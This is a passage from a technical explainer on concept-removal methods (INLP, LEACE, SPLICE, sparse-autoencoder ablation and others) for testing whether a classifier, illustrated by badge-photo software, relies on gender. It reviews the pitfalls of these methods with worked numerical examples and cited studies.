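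The predictions were also hard to change. Blurring reduced the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by 4.9 on average, yet 78% of the predictions stayed the same. Suppressing a feature reduced the lead by only 0.113, so it was unlikely to change any of them. This effect on the scores was small but well above that of suppressing random features, and counting only changed predictions would have missed it.

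Sharma suggests suppressing groups of related features but does not test this, so we don't know how large a group must be to change a prediction. The study covers one network and eight hand-picked features, and other features may matter more.

### Letting a probe choose what to remove

A tester can use a probe to find the direction to remove instead of listing words. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, projects the probe's direction out of every embedding, and repeats until new probes fail to predict it. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase grammatical properties from BERT.

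Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe can find the wrong direction even under ideal conditions. They assume that the embedding keeps the concept and the task in separate coordinates, and that the concept's coordinates alone are enough to classify every training example. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. If the task's coordinates also separate the concept's two classes among those examples, the probe with the largest margin puts weight on the task's coordinates too.

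The proof starts from a probe that uses only the concept's coordinates and tilts it slightly towards the task's coordinates. This moves the examples nearest the boundary further from it. The other examples were already further away than the margin, so a small enough tilt keeps them beyond the old margin. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, although it is no more accurate.

We can see the consequences in the toy classifier with coordinates for gender and sharpness. Suppose the men's photographs in the probe's training set are at (+1, −0.5) and the women's are at (−1, +0.5), so the women's happen to be sharper. A probe that uses only gender has a margin of 1. The best probe points along (0.89, −0.45) and has a margin of 1.12. Projecting this direction out affects two possible heads as follows:

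| Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|
| sharpness | 0.8 × sharpness + 0.4 × gender |
| sharpness + 0.5 × gender | sharpness + 0.5 × gender |

This removal makes the head that ignored gender favour men. It changes none of the scores from the other head, which already rated photographs of men a full point higher than equally sharp photographs of women. A tester who relied on the removal would wrongly conclude that the first head uses gender and the second does not.

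Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so a correct removal should not have changed their accuracy. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negations such as "never". Whenever the concept and the task were correlated, INLP eventually reduced this classifier to guessing. Even when stopped early, INLP made another classifier more sensitive to the concept. This classifier detected number words, the concept was sentence length, and the two labels agreed in 80% of the examples. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

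Kumar and colleagues therefore doubt conclusions drawn from drops in accuracy after INLP, including those of Elazar and colleagues. BERT lost a lot of accuracy when parts of speech were erased, but some of that loss may come from correlated information that the probes also removed. Comparing the loss with the effect of removing random directions doesn't rule this out, because random directions have no particular correlation with parts of speech. The objection applies less to the result for phrase boundaries, since erasing them left accuracy almost unchanged.

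The proof doesn't apply directly to SpLiCE, whose directions come from the text encoder, but it does apply when the vocabulary has no suitable word and the tester uses a gender probe instead.

### Erasure with a guarantee

Later methods impose a condition on the embeddings instead of searching for a good probe. The best known is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters explain in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) that linear classifiers can't predict an attribute if and only if its covariance with the embedding is zero. For a two-valued attribute, this means both groups have the same average embedding.

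Let **x** be an embedding minus the overall average, and **d** the women's average embedding minus the men's. Many linear maps send **d** to zero, and LEACE uses the one that moves the embeddings least on average:

> **P** = **W**<sup>−1</sup>(**I** − **qq**<sup>T</sup>)**W**

Here **W** is a whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, and **q** is **Wd** scaled to length 1. LEACE whitens the embedding, projects out **q**, and undoes the whitening. (If the embeddings don't vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.)

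**W**<sup>−1</sup>**q** points along **d**, so LEACE only ever subtracts a multiple of **d**. If the original linear head is kept, its score changes by the same multiple of **u** · **d**, which is the difference between women's and men's average scores. If the averages are equal, LEACE doesn't change any score, even when the head uses gender. This happens with the toy head whose score is sharpness + 0.5 × gender, because the women's sharper photographs exactly offset the gender term, which favors men.

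If the averages differ, LEACE removes the whole difference, even if blurry photographs caused all of it. An unchanged score after LEACE is therefore good evidence that the software doesn't score women lower on average, through proxies or otherwise. But the tester could have learned that by comparing the averages, and an unchanged score doesn't show that the head ignores gender.

The guarantee also doesn't prevent a head from treating men and women differently. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for half of the men, −1 for the other half and 0 for every woman. Men and women then have the same average, and logistic regression gives the coordinate no weight when it predicts gender. But a head that passes photographs above 0.5 on this coordinate passes half of the men and none of the women.

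### What erasure costs when the attribute and the task are correlated

Removing **d** also removes whatever else differs between the groups on average. If women's photographs are blurrier, LEACE removes some of the information about blur, and the software may then make worse decisions because it has lost information it could legitimately use.

To avoid this, Holsteg and colleagues designed SPLICE, a method unrelated to SpLiCE. Like LEACE, it removes the attribute, but it also leaves the embedding's covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. They tested it on biographies, removing gender while a classifier predicted whether the person was a professor. The more strongly gender and profession were correlated in the training sample, the larger SPLICE's advantage over LEACE was on a test sample where they were uncorrelated.

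They also changed language models without retraining the last layer. The models continued sentences about people in various jobs, and the researchers measured how the odds of "he" against "she" depended on gender stereotypes about the job and on factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". The numbers are the factors by which the odds rise with one unit of each, so 1 means no effect:

| Model | Removal | Stereotype | Fact |
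|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype effect. LEACE also weakened the factual effect, by more than half in the newer model. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect in the newer model but strengthened it in the older one. SPLICE's guarantee covers the covariance with the task label, but a model with a fixed last layer may respond to other things that SPLICE changes. In an experiment on celebrity photographs, Holsteg and colleagues removed smiling and preserved glasses, in a sample where the two usually coincided. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. If the last layer responds to glasses, its score could therefore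 change even though the tester meant to remove only smiles.

If the tester trains a new linear head without regularisation, the choice between the two methods makes no difference. Holsteg and colleagues prove that any two projections that remove the same directions then lead to identical predictions.

In the badge case, SPLICE would also need a task label to preserve. The staff's past decisions would be a bad choice, because if the staff were harder on women, SPLICE would preserve part of that bias. A measurement of sharpness would be safer.

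### Nonlinear traces

A nonlinear probe can detect differences between groups whose averages are equal. In the example with men at +1 and −1 and women at 0, the coordinate's absolute value identifies gender every time. With real embeddings too, a small neural network could still recover gender after Jourdan and colleagues applied LEACE to biographies embedded with four language models.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested five other methods, some of them designed to resist nonlinear probes. On three datasets of biographies and tweets embedded with BERT, even after the best of the five was applied, the attribute could still be predicted 8 to 14 points more accurately than by always guessing the more common group.

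Their own method, Obliviator, brought nonlinear probes close to that baseline. It alternates between two steps. The first trains an encoder to minimise a measure of dependence between the new embedding and the attribute, which is zero only if no function of one correlates with any function of the other. The second makes the information needed for the task easier to use.

Obliviator produces a new representation that the badge software's head was never fitted to, so it can show how much of a task needs the attribute but not what that head uses. With biographies embedded by a DeepSeek model, erasing gender only mildly lowered the accuracy of predicting professions, as long as the method had the profession labels. Accuracy fell more with BERT's embeddings. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss depends on how a particular model mixes gender with profession and need not reflect a link in the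 world. The loss also grew when they skewed the sample so that the attribute and the task coincided more often. A company whose female employees happened to upload worse photographs would therefore lose a lot of accuracy by erasing gender, even if the difference in photographs was peculiar to its collection.

Jourdan and colleagues' method, TaCo, deletes whole factors of the embeddings. It puts the embeddings of all the texts in a matrix and splits the matrix into 20 factors, for example by principal component analysis. It then perturbs each factor and measures how much the predictions of gender and of occupation vary (the total Sobol index). TaCo deletes factors starting with those that have the highest ratio of importance for gender to importance for occupation, then trains a new head for the task on the remaining factors. A small neural network recovered much less about gender after TaCo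 than after LEACE, and occupation accuracy fell only slightly.

Jourdan and colleagues argue that no model can recover what TaCo has deleted. This is true of the deleted factors, but the remaining ones can still contain information about gender, and they acknowledge that some factors mix gender with the task. TaCo's ranking method leaves these mixed factors in place, which makes sense if the goal is a fairer classifier that still works. A test of reliance should examine them first, because they matter for both gender and the decision. The tester could instead rank factors by their importance for gender alone, remove the highest-ranked ones, and run the software's original head on the rest.

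### Cues that spread inside the encoder

Every removal so far starts from a finished embedding, and by then the encoder may have let gender affect how it represents other things. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied how this happens with visual cues such as the background behind a bird. They made a second version of each image without the cue and kept the pairs in which the change lowered the score of the predicted class. Then they ran both versions through the classifier. At one layer at a time, they replaced the original image's internal states at the cue's location with those from the version without the cue. The share of the cue's effect that this undoes is

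> (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

If the score is 5 with the cue and 3 without it, a replacement that lowers the score to 3.2 undoes 90% of the effect, and one that lowers it only to 4.8 undoes 10%.

In 86 to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network, the replacement stopped working at some depth and stayed ineffective over consecutive layers. This began at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, much of the cue's effect had spread to other locations.

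The paper's subtitle refers to classifiers that "keep using visual cues after they are removed", but the original image contained the cue throughout, and the replacement affected only the cue's location at one layer. Wang and Lu didn't test removing named concepts from an embedding, which no longer has locations. Their result is still a reason to expect that removing a cue from one place late in the computation can miss much of its effect.

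In the badge software, the encoder might give "professional" a weight of 0.20 for a man and 0.12 for a woman with the same clothes, pose and lighting. If the head's response to "professional" is 1, the difference lowers the woman's score by 0.08. Deleting "woman", "lady" and "lipstick" from her code doesn't undo this. A tester can find this effect by decomposing matched photographs of a man and a woman and comparing the two codes word by word.

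## When removing a concept changes the prediction

Now suppose the tester deletes "woman" and the software switches to accepting the photograph. In the earlier example, the removal left the decision unchanged for 95% of classifiers that ignore gender and 60% of those that rely on it, so it changed the decision for 5% of the first kind and 40% of the second. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, a changed decision raises the probability that the software relies on gender from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%.

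A changed decision is much stronger evidence than an unchanged one, but its strength depends heavily on the 5% false positive rate. If 20% of the classifiers that ignore gender also changed their decision, the probability that the classifier relies on gender would be only 67%. A tester can find out how often false positives happen by making comparable removals unrelated to gender.

### Comparing the removal with other removals

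A photograph close to the threshold may pass after almost any deletion. Suppose the software passes photographs that score above 0, and the woman's reconstruction scores −0.010. Her code contains these words, among others:

| Word deleted | Weight | Head's response to the atom | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.40 | −0.05 | +0.010 |
| office | 0.30 | −0.06 | +0.008 |
| lanyard | 0.05 | −0.30 | +0.005 |
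| smile | 0.10 | +0.02 | −0.012 |

Deleting any one of "woman", "office" or "lanyard" lets the photograph pass. Deleting "woman" has the largest effect, but only because its weight in the decomposition is so large. Per unit of weight, the head responds six times as strongly to "lanyard" as to "woman".

Removing "woman" might change the prediction only because the edit is large. To check this, the tester can draw a random atom **c**<sub>k</sub> and subtract w<sub>j</sub>**c**<sub>k</sub> from the embedding, where w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of "woman". All atoms have length 1, so the two edits are equally large. Deleting random words from the code would be too weak a comparison, because nearly all of the 15,000 words have a weight of zero and deleting them removes nothing.

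For a linear head **u**, each of these edits changes the score by −w<sub>j</sub>(**u** · **c**<sub>k</sub>), so the tester only has to rank the response to "woman" among the responses to all atoms. If **u** has length 1, its response to a random direction in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. About a quarter of random directions would produce a response at least as strong as the −0.05 for "woman", and almost none would produce one as strong as the −0.30 for "lanyard".

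Random words are a stricter comparison than random directions, because a head that scores photographs will respond to many things that words describe. The fairest comparison uses words that appear in the codes of the company's photographs about as often as "woman" and with similar weights. If a fifth of these words each change the score as much as "woman" does when removed, the change is only weak evidence that the head relies on gender in particular.

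### Ablation specificity

The tester can also keep the removal the same and vary the head. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measures this for sparse autoencoders with a ratio called ablation specificity:

> specificity = drop in the intended output / average absolute change in the other outputs

A value near 1 means that the side effects are about as large as the intended effect.

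Bal first tested a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers. On this network, a well-trained sparse autoencoder reached a median specificity of 133.8. For GPT-2 features, the median was 1.63 (95% interval 0.05 to 5.34). The GPT-2 figure is very uncertain because only seven of the 83 concepts tested had a feature that matched well enough to count. The toy figure is a poor benchmark for real models, partly because each test input contained only one feature.

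For the badge software, the intended output is the zero-shot gender score. The other outputs can come from heads that predict things with no obvious link to gender, such as whether the photograph was taken indoors. These scores have different scales, so the tester should divide each change by the standard deviation of that head's scores. Suppose deleting "woman" lowers the gender score by 1.2 standard deviations and changes four other scores by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The average side effect is 0.2, so the specificity is 6. If the badge score changes by 0.25, the change is within the range of the side effects, so it is weak evidence that the software relies on gender. A change of 0.9 would be much harder to explain as a side effect.

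In the glasses experiment by Bhalla and colleagues, dividing the accuracy lost on glasses by the accuracy lost on gender gives a rough version of this ratio. It is 19 for the zero-shot classifiers (19 points against 1) and about 7 for the probes (29 against 4). Gender was the only other task in this comparison, so a different choice of task could have changed the ratio a lot. The ratio also becomes huge when the side effects are close to zero, so a tester should report both losses along with it.

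### How the solver affects the size of the change

The weight of "woman" depends on the solver as well as the photograph. The four made-up atoms at right angles, whose similarities to the photograph were 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10, show how much:

| λ | Weight of "woman" | Weight after rescaling the code to length 1 | Similarity to the full code after deleting "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
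| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

For a head that points along "woman", the second column shows the drop in score without rescaling, and the third shows the drop with rescaling and fixed divisors. The photograph and the head are the same in every row, but raising λ from 0 to 0.3 cuts the drop without rescaling by two thirds and increases the drop with rescaling by a third.

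In the experiment by Peirone and colleagues, zeroing one concept changed the similarity of two videos much more with SpLiCE than with GRACE. The last column helps explain this difference, because deleting the top concept removes more of a code when most of the code's weight is on a few concepts.

GRACE measures the similarity between the embedding and every concept, multiplies each similarity by a learned factor between 0 and 1, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. A training setting controls how concentrated the weights are.

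Peirone and colleagues see SpLiCE's larger drop as a weakness, but a smaller drop doesn't necessarily make for a better test of reliance. If a method spreads the evidence for gender over twenty words, deleting any one of them will have little effect, even on a classifier that relies heavily on gender. Peirone and colleagues don't claim that GRACE's concepts cause the model's behaviour.

They also trained classifiers to predict a video's setting, such as cooking or sports, from the concept weights alone. The classifiers used an average of 633 concepts with SpLiCE's weights and about 28 with GRACE's, but the SpLiCE classifiers were more accurate (mean average precision of 86.1 against 73.3). So SpLiCE can concentrate its weight on a few concepts in each video and still use different concepts for similar videos. The effect of deleting one concept would then vary a lot between inputs.

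A tester can limit the solver's influence by trying several values of λ and a second solver, such as nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit. Reporting the head's response **u** · **c**<sub>j</sub> separately from the weight also helps, because the response depends on the dictionary and the head but not on the solver.

### Content that the word brings with it

An atom for "woman" may contain more than gender. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for gender and one for make-up, and the badge head responds only to make-up:

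> "woman" = (0.8, 0.6), "make-up" = (0, 1)
>
> head **u** = (0, −1)

If a photograph's code gives "woman" a weight of 0.25, deleting it raises the score by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Deleting a random atom might change the score much less, so the result would pass the first control even though the entire effect comes from the make-up coordinate.

This can happen even when the photograph shows no make-up. The original head gives a woman without make-up, at (0.25, 0), a score of 0. Without a penalty, the best nonnegative code has a weight of 0.20 on "woman" and none on "make-up", so the reconstruction is (0.16, 0.12) and scores −0.12. Deleting "woman" brings the score back to 0, but this removes make-up that the reconstruction added and that the original software never penalised. Comparing the scores of the original and the reconstruction would expose this error.

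If the two scores agree, the tester can split the "woman" atom into two parts. In this example, it is 0.6 times the "make-up" atom plus (0.8, 0), and the head doesn't respond to the second part. In a real dictionary, the tester would choose words for the suspected companions, find the combination of their atoms closest to "woman", and multiply both that combination and the remainder by **u**. Including "lady" among those words would move gender itself into the combination, and the remainder would then seem to have little effect on the score even if the head relied on gender.

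Some concepts often appear together in a dataset, as "woman" and "swimwear" do in CIFAR100. Bhalla and colleagues found that at least 70 of its 600 images of women show them in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed. A classifier trained on these images could respond to bare skin, and deleting "woman" could change its output if the atom for "woman" also partly encodes bare skin.

Comparing matched photographs is a more direct check. If photographs of the same woman with and without make-up get different scores, and photographs of a man and a woman without make-up get the same score, make-up explains the result better than gender does. The woman may still have a valid complaint if make-up is a proxy for gender.

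### When the name is wrong

SpLiCE's atoms are named in advance, but a word can get weight in an image that doesn't show what the word names. Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE describes ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers mainly as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which is a sensible description of a black retriever with poodle-like fur. But if deleting "poodle" lowers the classifier's score for "curly-coated retriever", the classifier probably relies on curly fur, since the picture contains no poodle.

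GRACE produces similar cases. Peirone and colleagues report that the strongest concept for ImageNet's rickshaws is "tokyo", and that "casio g", part of the name of a watch, is often active for devices with digital displays that aren't watches. If deleting "casio g" from a photograph of a digital clock changes the prediction, that doesn't show that the classifier relies on watches.

Writing in a photograph can have the same effect. In one example from Bhalla and colleagues, the code included the words on a sign. The print on a lanyard might therefore add a weight on "visitor" to the code for a badge photograph.

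The tester can find these errors by looking at inputs without the concept. "Lilac flowers" is a common concept for monarch butterflies, and Bhalla and colleagues confirmed that nearly half of the butterfly images in ImageNet's validation set had purple flowers. The other images can serve as a control. If "lilac flowers" has a similar weight in them, it stands for something else, perhaps the butterfly itself.

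For the badge software, the tester should look for photographs of men in which the "woman" atom has a nonzero weight. If most of these men have long hair, the atom partly detects long hair. When the head is linear, comparing the effect of the same edit on men and women wouldn't reveal this, because subtracting a given amount of an atom changes every photograph's score by the same amount.

Learned atoms are easier to misname because someone has to label them afterwards. In the toy network, Bal found an atom that was the closest match for two features pointing in opposite directions. Its similarity to the first feature was 0.9997, ignoring sign, but the atom was active whenever only the second was present and never when only the first was. Anyone who labelled the atom as the first feature because of this similarity and then deleted it would attribute the effect to the wrong feature.

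In GPT-2, the same atom was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The similarities ranged from 0.30 to 0.70, so some of these matches were poor. The autoencoder may have had no separate atom for those concepts.

A probe's direction can be misnamed too, even if the probe is accurate. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on the image classifier ResNet50 to detect 148 kinds of object. The standard probe for horses, for example, was trained on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected horse-free images that this probe had misclassified as containing horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from other horse-free images. On new images, where chance was 50%, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the objects, compared with 81% for the standard probes.

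The directions of the two probes had an average similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the standard probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

The procedure probably exaggerates this. The second probe was trained without images of horses, but its positive examples were images that scored highly on the first probe, whose training images included horses. Learning to separate those high-scoring images from ordinary ones partly copies the first probe, including anything it correctly learned about horses. Even so, the second probe shows that accuracy alone can't establish what a direction represents. If the tester projects out a gender probe's direction instead of deleting words, the decision could change because the projection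 removes information about long hair or make-up that the probe learned to use.

### Edited embeddings that no photograph produces

Deleting "woman" but leaving "bride" and "lipstick" may produce an embedding that the encoder would never produce from a real photograph. A linear head's score still changes by exactly −w<sub>j</sub>(**u** · **c**<sub>j</sub>), so the main danger is misreading the result as a prediction about a different person. A nonlinear head may behave unexpectedly, because nobody trained or tested it on embeddings like this.

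A rough check is to measure the distance from the edited embedding to the nearest reconstruction of a real photograph, and do the same for photographs left out of the comparison set. If the edited embedding is farther away than 99% of those photographs, the result concerns inputs the software is very unlikely to receive. Replacing the concept's weight with its average, or with its weight in a similar photograph, usually keeps the embedding closer to real ones than setting the weight to zero.

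This problem also explains why the classifier's ordinary behaviour may not show what a removal would do. Suppose "woman" and "blur" have equal weights in every photograph, and consider two heads:

> head A: score = −1 × woman
>
> head B: score = −1 × blur

Head A's score equals head B's on every photograph. In a photograph where both weights are 0.4, deleting "woman" raises head A's score by 0.4 and doesn't change head B's. A head with a response of +1 to "woman" and −2 to "blur" would also fit the scores, but deleting "woman" would lower its score by 0.4. Deleting "woman" could therefore have an effect of any size and either sign, given these photographs and scores.

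Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Let F(**h**) be the model's output for an internal state **h**, and **Δ**(**h**) the edit. To a first approximation, the edit's average effect is

> average of **Δ**(**h**) · ∇F(**h**),

where the gradient ∇F(**h**) lists how fast the output changes with each number in **h**. Now take a vector **v** in whose direction the natural inputs don't vary, and one of those inputs, **h**<sub>1</sub>. Adding **v** · (**h** − **h**<sub>1</sub>) to F doesn't change the output for any natural input, because this term is zero for all of them. But it changes the effect of the edit by **v** times the average edit. If the average edit points partly outside the directions in which the inputs vary, the observed inputs and outputs don't determine its effect. No correlation, significance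 test or probe computed from them can, unless the tester knows more about F.

If a tester knows that the badge software's head is linear, they can determine it completely from the original embeddings and exact scores of at least 513 photographs, provided the embeddings vary in all 512 dimensions. They can then calculate the effect of any edit. The result will be unreliable for directions in which the embeddings barely vary, unless the scores are very precise. Pass or fail decisions alone give much less information about the head than scores do.

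### Why correlations predict removals badly

A simpler approach is to look at how the score changes with the weight of "woman" alone. This can give the wrong sign even for a linear head. Suppose the head's response to "woman" is +0.05 and its response to "blur" is −0.5. If the weight of "blur" rises by 0.4 on average for each unit of "woman", the slope is

> 0.05 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.15.

Photographs with more "woman" score lower, but deleting the word would lower their scores further.

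Guo and colleagues divide the gap between such a slope and the actual first-order effect into three parts. The first arises when the output is a curved function of the input, and the second when the size of the edit and the gradient vary together. Both are zero for a linear head. The third comes from everything else that varies with the concept, such as the blur in this example, and can be large for any head.

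They tested these predictions on four language models: GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had a sparse autoencoder at one layer, and the tasks included naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They removed one feature at a time and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with two predictions, one from the model's gradient and the other from a linear probe fitted to the feature's activity at the last word of the prompt.

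Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Many features were inactive at the last word but active earlier, so the probe predicted that removing them would change nothing. A probe for a single image embedding wouldn't have this problem, because there are no earlier words. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to CLIP, although correlated content is still a problem there.

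One example also shows that a large edit doesn't always have a large effect. Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method had ranked first barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

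The gradient can also be inaccurate for large changes. When Guo and colleagues added a feature's direction to the model's state at the feature's highest observed activity, the gradient almost always predicted the sign of the effect. At five times that level, the predicted effect was off by more than half for most features. With a linear head and no rescaling, the gradient is **u**, so the prediction is exact for a change of any size. For a nonlinear head, the tester should run the removal itself and use the gradient only to choose which concepts to test.

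### Repeating the removal with another dictionary

If the classifier relies on the concept "woman", removing it should have a similar effect with another reasonable dictionary. Sparse autoencoders allow a demanding version of this test, because retraining one with a different random seed produces different atoms.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five autoencoders that differed only in their seed, and paired each sampled feature with the one in another autoencoder that pointed in the most similar direction, without using any feature twice. Li then removed the two features separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output on 500 new images:

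> error = total squared difference between the two changes / total squared size of the first change

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first change.

| Encoder and layer | Atoms | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
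| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder's atoms had stayed at their random starting directions, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained features. A lenient threshold therefore doesn't explain the passes. But at DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 most closely matched pairs failed. Two atoms can point in nearly the same direction yet be active in different parts of an image. Results were similar for the single vector per image that a classifier would use, with 13 to 69% of pairs passing.

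The 12% may be unusually low, because the autoencoders for that layer had 552 active features for each image patch, which is not very sparse. Li also trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 images. These percentages aren't estimates for SpLiCE, because its fixed list of words involves no training and so has no seed to vary.

The choices that could change SpLiCE's result are λ, the vocabulary, the image mean and the solver. The tester can vary these and compare the removals with the same error measure. Li also applied the measure to what the two features contribute before the encoder's later layers process it. There it equals

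> 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the similarity of the two atoms, ρ is the similarity of their weights across the inputs, and r is the overall size of the second atom's weights relative to the first's. This version needs less computation and gave the wrong result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

When the tester changes only λ, the atom stays the same and c is 1. In the example with four made-up atoms, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the weight of "woman" from 0.25 to 0.15. For this one photograph, "woman" has an r of 0.6 and a ρ of 1, so its error is 0.16 and it passes. The weight of "smile" falls from 0.15 to 0.05, so its error is 0.44 and it fails. The threshold is loose, since "woman" passes even though its effect has shrunk by 40%.

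Changing the vocabulary is a harder test. In the earlier near-synonym example, "glasses" had a weight of 0.25 and "eyewear" had none. With a vocabulary that lacks "glasses", "eyewear" gets 0.21. If the tester deletes only "glasses", there is nothing to delete from the second decomposition, and the error is 1. If the tester deletes both words wherever they appear, r is 0.84 and c is 0.88, so the error is 0.23 and the removal passes. The effect therefore comes from the words as a group more than from either one.

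Two vocabularies that perform alike on one dataset can also perform differently on another. Peirone and colleagues ran GRACE with one vocabulary from ImageNet captions and another from LAION. On ImageNet, agreement with CLIP's predictions was almost the same, at 60.2% and 59.9%. On a flower dataset, it was 41.8% with the first vocabulary and 31.9% with the second.

For the woman's photograph, the tester could choose three values of λ and three vocabularies in advance, then delete the same group of gender words in all nine combinations. If the score rises by a similar amount each time, and by more than when matched groups of unrelated words are deleted, the choice of dictionary probably doesn't explain the rise. If the score rises in only four of the nine, the tester should report all nine results.

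## Testing the method on classifiers whose reliance is known

The last two sections used made-up rates: removing the gender concept leaves the decision unchanged for 95% of classifiers that ignore gender and 60% of those that rely on it. To measure the real rates, a tester has to run the ablation on classifiers whose reliance on gender is known from some other source, and count how often the decision stays unchanged in each group. The rates can't be measured on the badge software, because nobody knows whether it relies on gender.

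The value of such a test depends on how we know what the classifier relies on. The first test in the table is the least independent of the ablation.

| Test | Source of the known answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | the explanation's own ranking of concepts | it uses the same kind of edit that it is supposed to validate |
| Planted correlation | biased training data, plus a check on balanced data | the planted cue may be easier to remove than the disputed one |
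| Edited input | the classifier's response to a changed image or text | the edit may change other things too |

### Deletion and insertion scores

A deletion score tests whether the concepts that an explanation ranks highest are necessary for the prediction. The tester removes those concepts and measures how far the prediction falls. An insertion score tests whether they are sufficient. The tester starts without any concepts, adds the top ones back, and measures how quickly the prediction returns.

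*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) used both scores to evaluate a method for explaining ordinary image classifiers. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short descriptions, such as "pointy ears" for cats, and CLIP estimates how well each description fits each region of a set of images. The method uses these estimates as fixed weights and learns one direction in the classifier's feature space for each description, so that the weighted directions add up to the classifier's features. SpLiCE instead fixes the directions and solves for the weights.

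Akash and colleagues compared their method with three others that learn unnamed concepts by matrix factorisation. These are the deletion scores, where a higher score means a steeper fall:

| Method | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| language-anchored | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
| FACE | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.545 | 0.631 | 0.455 |

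When Akash and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with learned ones, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The insertion score fell much less, from 0.973 to 0.942, and the classifier still made the same predictions from the reconstructions as from the original features. They conclude that the descriptions steer the method towards directions that matter to the classifier.

The deletion scores support that conclusion, because the edited features went through the classifier's original head. But they don't show that the names are right. If somebody swapped two labels in a finished explanation, so that the direction for blur was called "woman", the explanation would be false, but its score would stay the same because each deletion would have the same effect as before. A label could also be wrong without a swap. If a clinic's photographs of diseased eyes all have a tag in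 one corner, the direction learned for "bright exudate flecks" could also encode the tag. Deleting that direction would then lower the prediction sharply, and the explanation would score highly despite naming the wrong cue.

Deletion scores also depend on how the method divides up the evidence. With the language-anchored method, the ImageNet score rose from 0.860 with 10 concepts per class to 0.956 with 100. FACE came first on two of the three datasets. Akash and colleagues attribute this to FACE being trained to match the classifier's outputs, which lets it use directions that nobody can interpret. The explanation with the highest deletion score may therefore not be the easiest to understand.

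The circularity is worse in the deletion test by Ozdemir and colleagues, because they removed terms from the scores of their own method, EZPC, instead of running CLIP's own head on edited embeddings. EZPC scores a class by summing one term per concept. On 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, removing the ten largest terms changed 16.9% of the predictions, while removing ten random terms changed 1.4%. They take this gap as evidence that CLIP uses the concepts causally.

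According to its formula, the test subtracts the terms from EZPC's own total. The drop in the score is therefore by definition the sum of the subtracted terms, and the ten largest terms in a sum always add up to at least as much as ten random ones. The drop would have been large even if CLIP didn't use the concepts at all. The share of changed predictions is more informative, since it shows that ten concepts out of 4,751 can determine a prediction, although that prediction is still EZPC's rather than CLIP's.

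EZPC and CLIP chose different classes for 7.1% of images in this dataset before any concept was removed, while removing the largest term changed only 5.9% of EZPC's predictions. Subtracting a term also leaves much of the concept in place, because the learned directions have an average similarity of 0.75 to one another. A better test of what CLIP uses would project the directions out of the original embedding and run CLIP's own head on the result. This would remove one source of circularity, but the concept names would still need evidence from outside the decomposition.

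### Planted correlations

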